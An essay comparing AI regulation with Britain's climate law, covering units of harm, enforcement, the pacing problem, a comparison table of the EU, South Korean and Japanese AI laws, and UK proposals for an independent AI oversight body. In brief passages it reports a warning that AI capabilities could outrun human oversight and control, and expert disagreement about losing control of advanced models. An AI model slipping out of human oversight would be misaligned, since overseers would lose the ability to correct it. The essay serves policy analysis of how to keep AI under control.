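A climate law can set a single target because every greenhouse gas can be converted into one unit, carbon dioxide equivalent. Officials multiply the tonnes of each gas by how much it warms the planet over a century compared with carbon dioxide, so a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They can then add the emissions from a dairy farm to those from a power station.

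People can still dispute the unit, as New Zealand's argument over methane showed. Britain calculates three totals: emissions within its borders, emissions by its residents and firms anywhere, and emissions from everything its people consume. But once a government has settled the method, anyone can check whether the country has emitted more than 535 million tonnes.

AI harms have no common unit. For example, nobody has a rate for converting unfair job rejections into car crashes. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, sorts AI systems by what they do and proposes different tests for each kind. Software that allocates jobs or loans should be equally accurate for different groups of people, software used in criminal punishment should be as accurate as possible overall, and self-driving vehicles should be physically safe. Park used these differences to argue against uniform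 rules for all high-risk AI, as in the EU's law, which was then a draft.

Politicians haven't settled how much harm to accept either. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by British MPs, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, beginning with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

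An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Each level would require its own safeguards. The levels could define a company's obligations, but they could not serve as a carbon budget does, because they can't be added up across models the way tonnes of emissions can across chimneys.

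Computing power can be added up, and South Korea already uses it as a threshold. But the same amount of computing can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, whereas a tonne of coal releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide. A target for reducing reported incidents would be worse, because companies could meet it by reporting less.

German judges compared two numbers when they reviewed the 2030 climate target, but AI statutes have no unit that would allow such a comparison. Judges in AI cases will more often have to ask whether a company or ministry followed a proper procedure, as British judges did with the carbon budget plans.

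### Governments, firms and information

The climate evidence on advisers, courts and backsliding is mostly about how governments behave. It applies directly to Japan's AI law, which mainly places duties on the government, and to the deadlines that the EU's AI Act sets for the Commission. It is a poor guide to whether a bank will test its credit-scoring software properly. Instrument laws such as Britain's carbon price floor, which had a clearer effect on emissions than any framework law, are a better comparison for rules on companies.

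One advantage of statutes that bind firms is that a regulator can fine a company, while nobody fines a government for missing a carbon budget. But companies' duties still depend on officials finishing the detailed rules. The EU's late standards caused much the same trouble as Papua New Guinea's missing regulations and Austria's missing targets, so this part of the climate record carries over well to AI.

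Information is harder to get in AI than in climate policy. Officials can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they can't judge an AI model without access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Its chair, Liam Byrne, told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted a lot of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's safety work. Byrne posted a transcript of the exchange the same day (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

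### Cheaper clean technology, more capable AI

Technical progress has mostly made climate targets easier to meet, as with gas, wind power and electric cars in Britain. Even a government that did little after setting a target could find it easier to meet ten years later.

Progress in AI gives regulators more to do, because rules written for software that ranks job applicants now have to cover agents that act on their own. A government that doesn't adapt falls behind. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. MPs on the business committee also worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control after release.

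The contrast is only partial. Better AI can find security flaws in important systems, which helps if somebody can install the fix in time. Clean technology also needed government help. Diski and Collington trace the growth of British offshore wind to concentrated support between 2010 and 2016, including guaranteed prices and planning deadlines. A government could similarly fund better and cheaper ways to test AI models, which would make AI rules easier to comply with over time. The business committee thinks Britain could export such testing.

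### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than lawmakers can write rules for it, which scholars call the pacing problem. The first of the EU's AI standards took effect nearly three and a half years after the Commission requested it. South Korea's decree came just 13 months after the Act passed, but AI can change a lot in that time. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better reporting may explain part of that rise, but officials who began drafting a rule in May would still have had very different information.

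Carbon budgets can be set twelve years ahead because a tonne of carbon dioxide will be as useful a measure in 2038 as it is now. In 2014, Parliament could only have guessed at a suitable computing threshold for the AI models of 2026.

Legislating earlier has its own difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is expensive. Climate law deals with the late stage, since the science is clear but millions of homes already have gas boilers. AI lawmakers face both stages at once, because the harm from nude deepfakes became obvious within a couple of years, while experts still disagree about whether people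 could lose control of an advanced model.

A framework statute is one answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because Parliament can create an authority early and leave the rules until it knows more, much as Davies and Smakman recommend. But this helps only if the delegated rules arrive sooner than a new Act would. In the EU they often haven't, whereas the ban on nudification apps that lawmakers wrote into the statute itself applied within months. Delegation makes more sense for details that will need regular revision, such as computing thresholds, than for harms that are already widely recognised.

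### Who reports on the government

AI statutes rarely create anything like Britain's Climate Change Committee (CCC), which reports on the government whether or not ministers approve. Japan's AI headquarters is made up of the cabinet, and South Korea's strategy committee helps make government policy. The EU has a panel of independent scientists, but it advises on enforcement and warns about particular models. The Commission reviews how the AI Act is working, including its own role in it.

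The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was the kind of blunt warning that the CCC gives. But the prime minister chose to publish it, and another might have kept it private.

### Five questions put to four laws

The table applies the five accountability questions to the UK's climate law and to the AI laws now in force in the EU, South Korea and Japan.

| Question | UK Climate Change Act | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
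|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it oblige anyone to do? | Government must set budgets, plan for them and meet them | Firms must avoid banned uses and control risks | Firms must tell users, label output and manage risks | Government must write a plan and guidelines, and firms must cooperate |
| Who is responsible, and to whom? | The minister, to Parliament | Firms, to national authorities or the AI Office | Firms, to the science ministry | The cabinet, with no separate overseer |
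| How does anyone check? | Emissions figures and the CCC's report | Firms' own assessments, outside testers and inspections | Ministry investigations, mostly on hold | By reading the plan, with no test for firms |
| What happens if they fail? | Explanation to Parliament, possible court case, no fine | Fines and limits on sale | Corrective order, then a small fine | Nothing specified |
| What if the detailed rules are late? | Existing budgets still apply, but trading duties on firms wait | Most duties start on fixed dates anyway | Duties apply, but the ministry can withhold fines | Existing laws still apply |

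Only the UK Act requires a measurable result for the whole country. The duties on firms in the EU and South Korea depend on terms that officials or courts still have to interpret, and Japan's government can meet most of its duties by publishing documents.

Responsibility is clearest in the UK, where one minister answers to Parliament. In the EU it depends on 27 countries setting up their authorities. South Korea's firms answer to a ministry that also promotes their industry. Critics attacked the same combination in Canada's bill. Davies and Smakman found in studies of medicines and finance that giving regulators extra goals such as innovation can weaken safety work without much public benefit.

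The UK has an independent adviser and a published emissions total to check its climate progress, while many AI firms in the EU assess themselves. Davies and Smakman recommend that regulators and independent bodies lead in developing the tests for AI, so that companies can't design tests they are sure to pass.

The EU has the heaviest penalties, although by early December no authority had reported fining an AI company under the AI Act. South Korea's fines are far smaller, and British ministers have faced only court orders to rewrite their climate plans.

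The UK is the best protected against delay, because its carbon budgets are set years ahead. The EU needed a new law to postpone its duties, but in South Korea a ministry can hold back the fines by itself. Japan has few rules that could be delayed.

### A climate committee for AI?

Several British proposals would create a stronger public body for AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes turning the AI Security Institute into an independent technical body. If the government starts with a narrow bill, the think tank wants it to build regulators' capacity and scientific understanding of the most advanced models.

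In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, proposes an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks to the whole system. The bill's text, published by UK Parliament, would open AI businesses to outside audits and require the authority to run long-term public engagement. Diski and Collington suggest that engaging the public should perhaps have been an aim of the Climate Change Act too. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a single regulator that sets policy, monitors performance and enforces the rules.

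These bodies would mainly supervise companies or study the technology. A body modelled on the CCC would also report every year on whether ministers were carrying out their own duties.

There are good objections to an AI version of the CCC. The CCC's authority rests partly on arithmetic, while an AI committee would have to defend judgements that are easier to dispute. It would need information from companies, which might cooperate less after a critical report unless the law gave it a right of access. A yearly report may also be too slow. One of Diski and Collington's interviewees warned that a committee of experts can provoke the complaint that "someone without electoral authority" is governing the country, and British Conservatives now make a similar complaint about the CCC. Most of the interviewees opposed making the CCC's advice binding, but if an AI committee's advice were not binding,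 ministers could ignore it as often as they have ignored the CCC's yearly recommendations.

The best argument for such a committee is that many of the problems with AI statutes are easy to check. A committee could report that standards were running a year late, or that a regulator had no staff, without needing a unit of harm. It could have warned that the EU's standards were late well before companies were days away from their deadline.

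Statutory targets are harder to design for AI than for climate. A law could require independent testing of every model above a certain hazard level before release, or reports of serious incidents within a set number of hours. These targets would measure compliance with procedures, so a country could meet all of them and still suffer a serious accident. But they would be easier to enforce than a general duty to make AI safe, because a court would have no figure to check that duty against.

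### Britain waits for other countries

After winning the 2024 election, Labour said it would legislate to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not yet introduced a bill. In September 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he later said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. A lawyer told Tech Policy Press that this was an overstatement, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but usually commits no crime.

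On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI in good hands. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Asked about a bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027, but the government has set no timetable for a bill.

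Britain has a reason to seek international agreement before legislating, because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models and British law reaches them only in part. Climate policy offers a precedent, since the Kyoto Protocol set Britain a national target, measured against 1990 emissions, a decade before the Climate Change Act. If the compact produced an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, a later statute could build on it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

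Kyoto also shows that a global agreement can stall when the United States stays out. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it in 2004, seven years after countries had agreed on it. In September Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called there for a single set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain passed its climate law without waiting for the United States, and dozens of countries later passed their own.

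Some of the powers the business committee found missing don't depend on a treaty. Only Parliament can give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, or require companies to report incidents in Britain. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government does plan to pass, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham accepts that it doesn't fully deal with AI.

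Waiting for the summit would also leave little time to pass a law before the next general election, which is due by August 2029. The Climate Change Act took 20 months to go from draft bill to law, even with support from all the main parties. At the same speed, an AI bill that began after the November 2027 summit would pass in July 2029.
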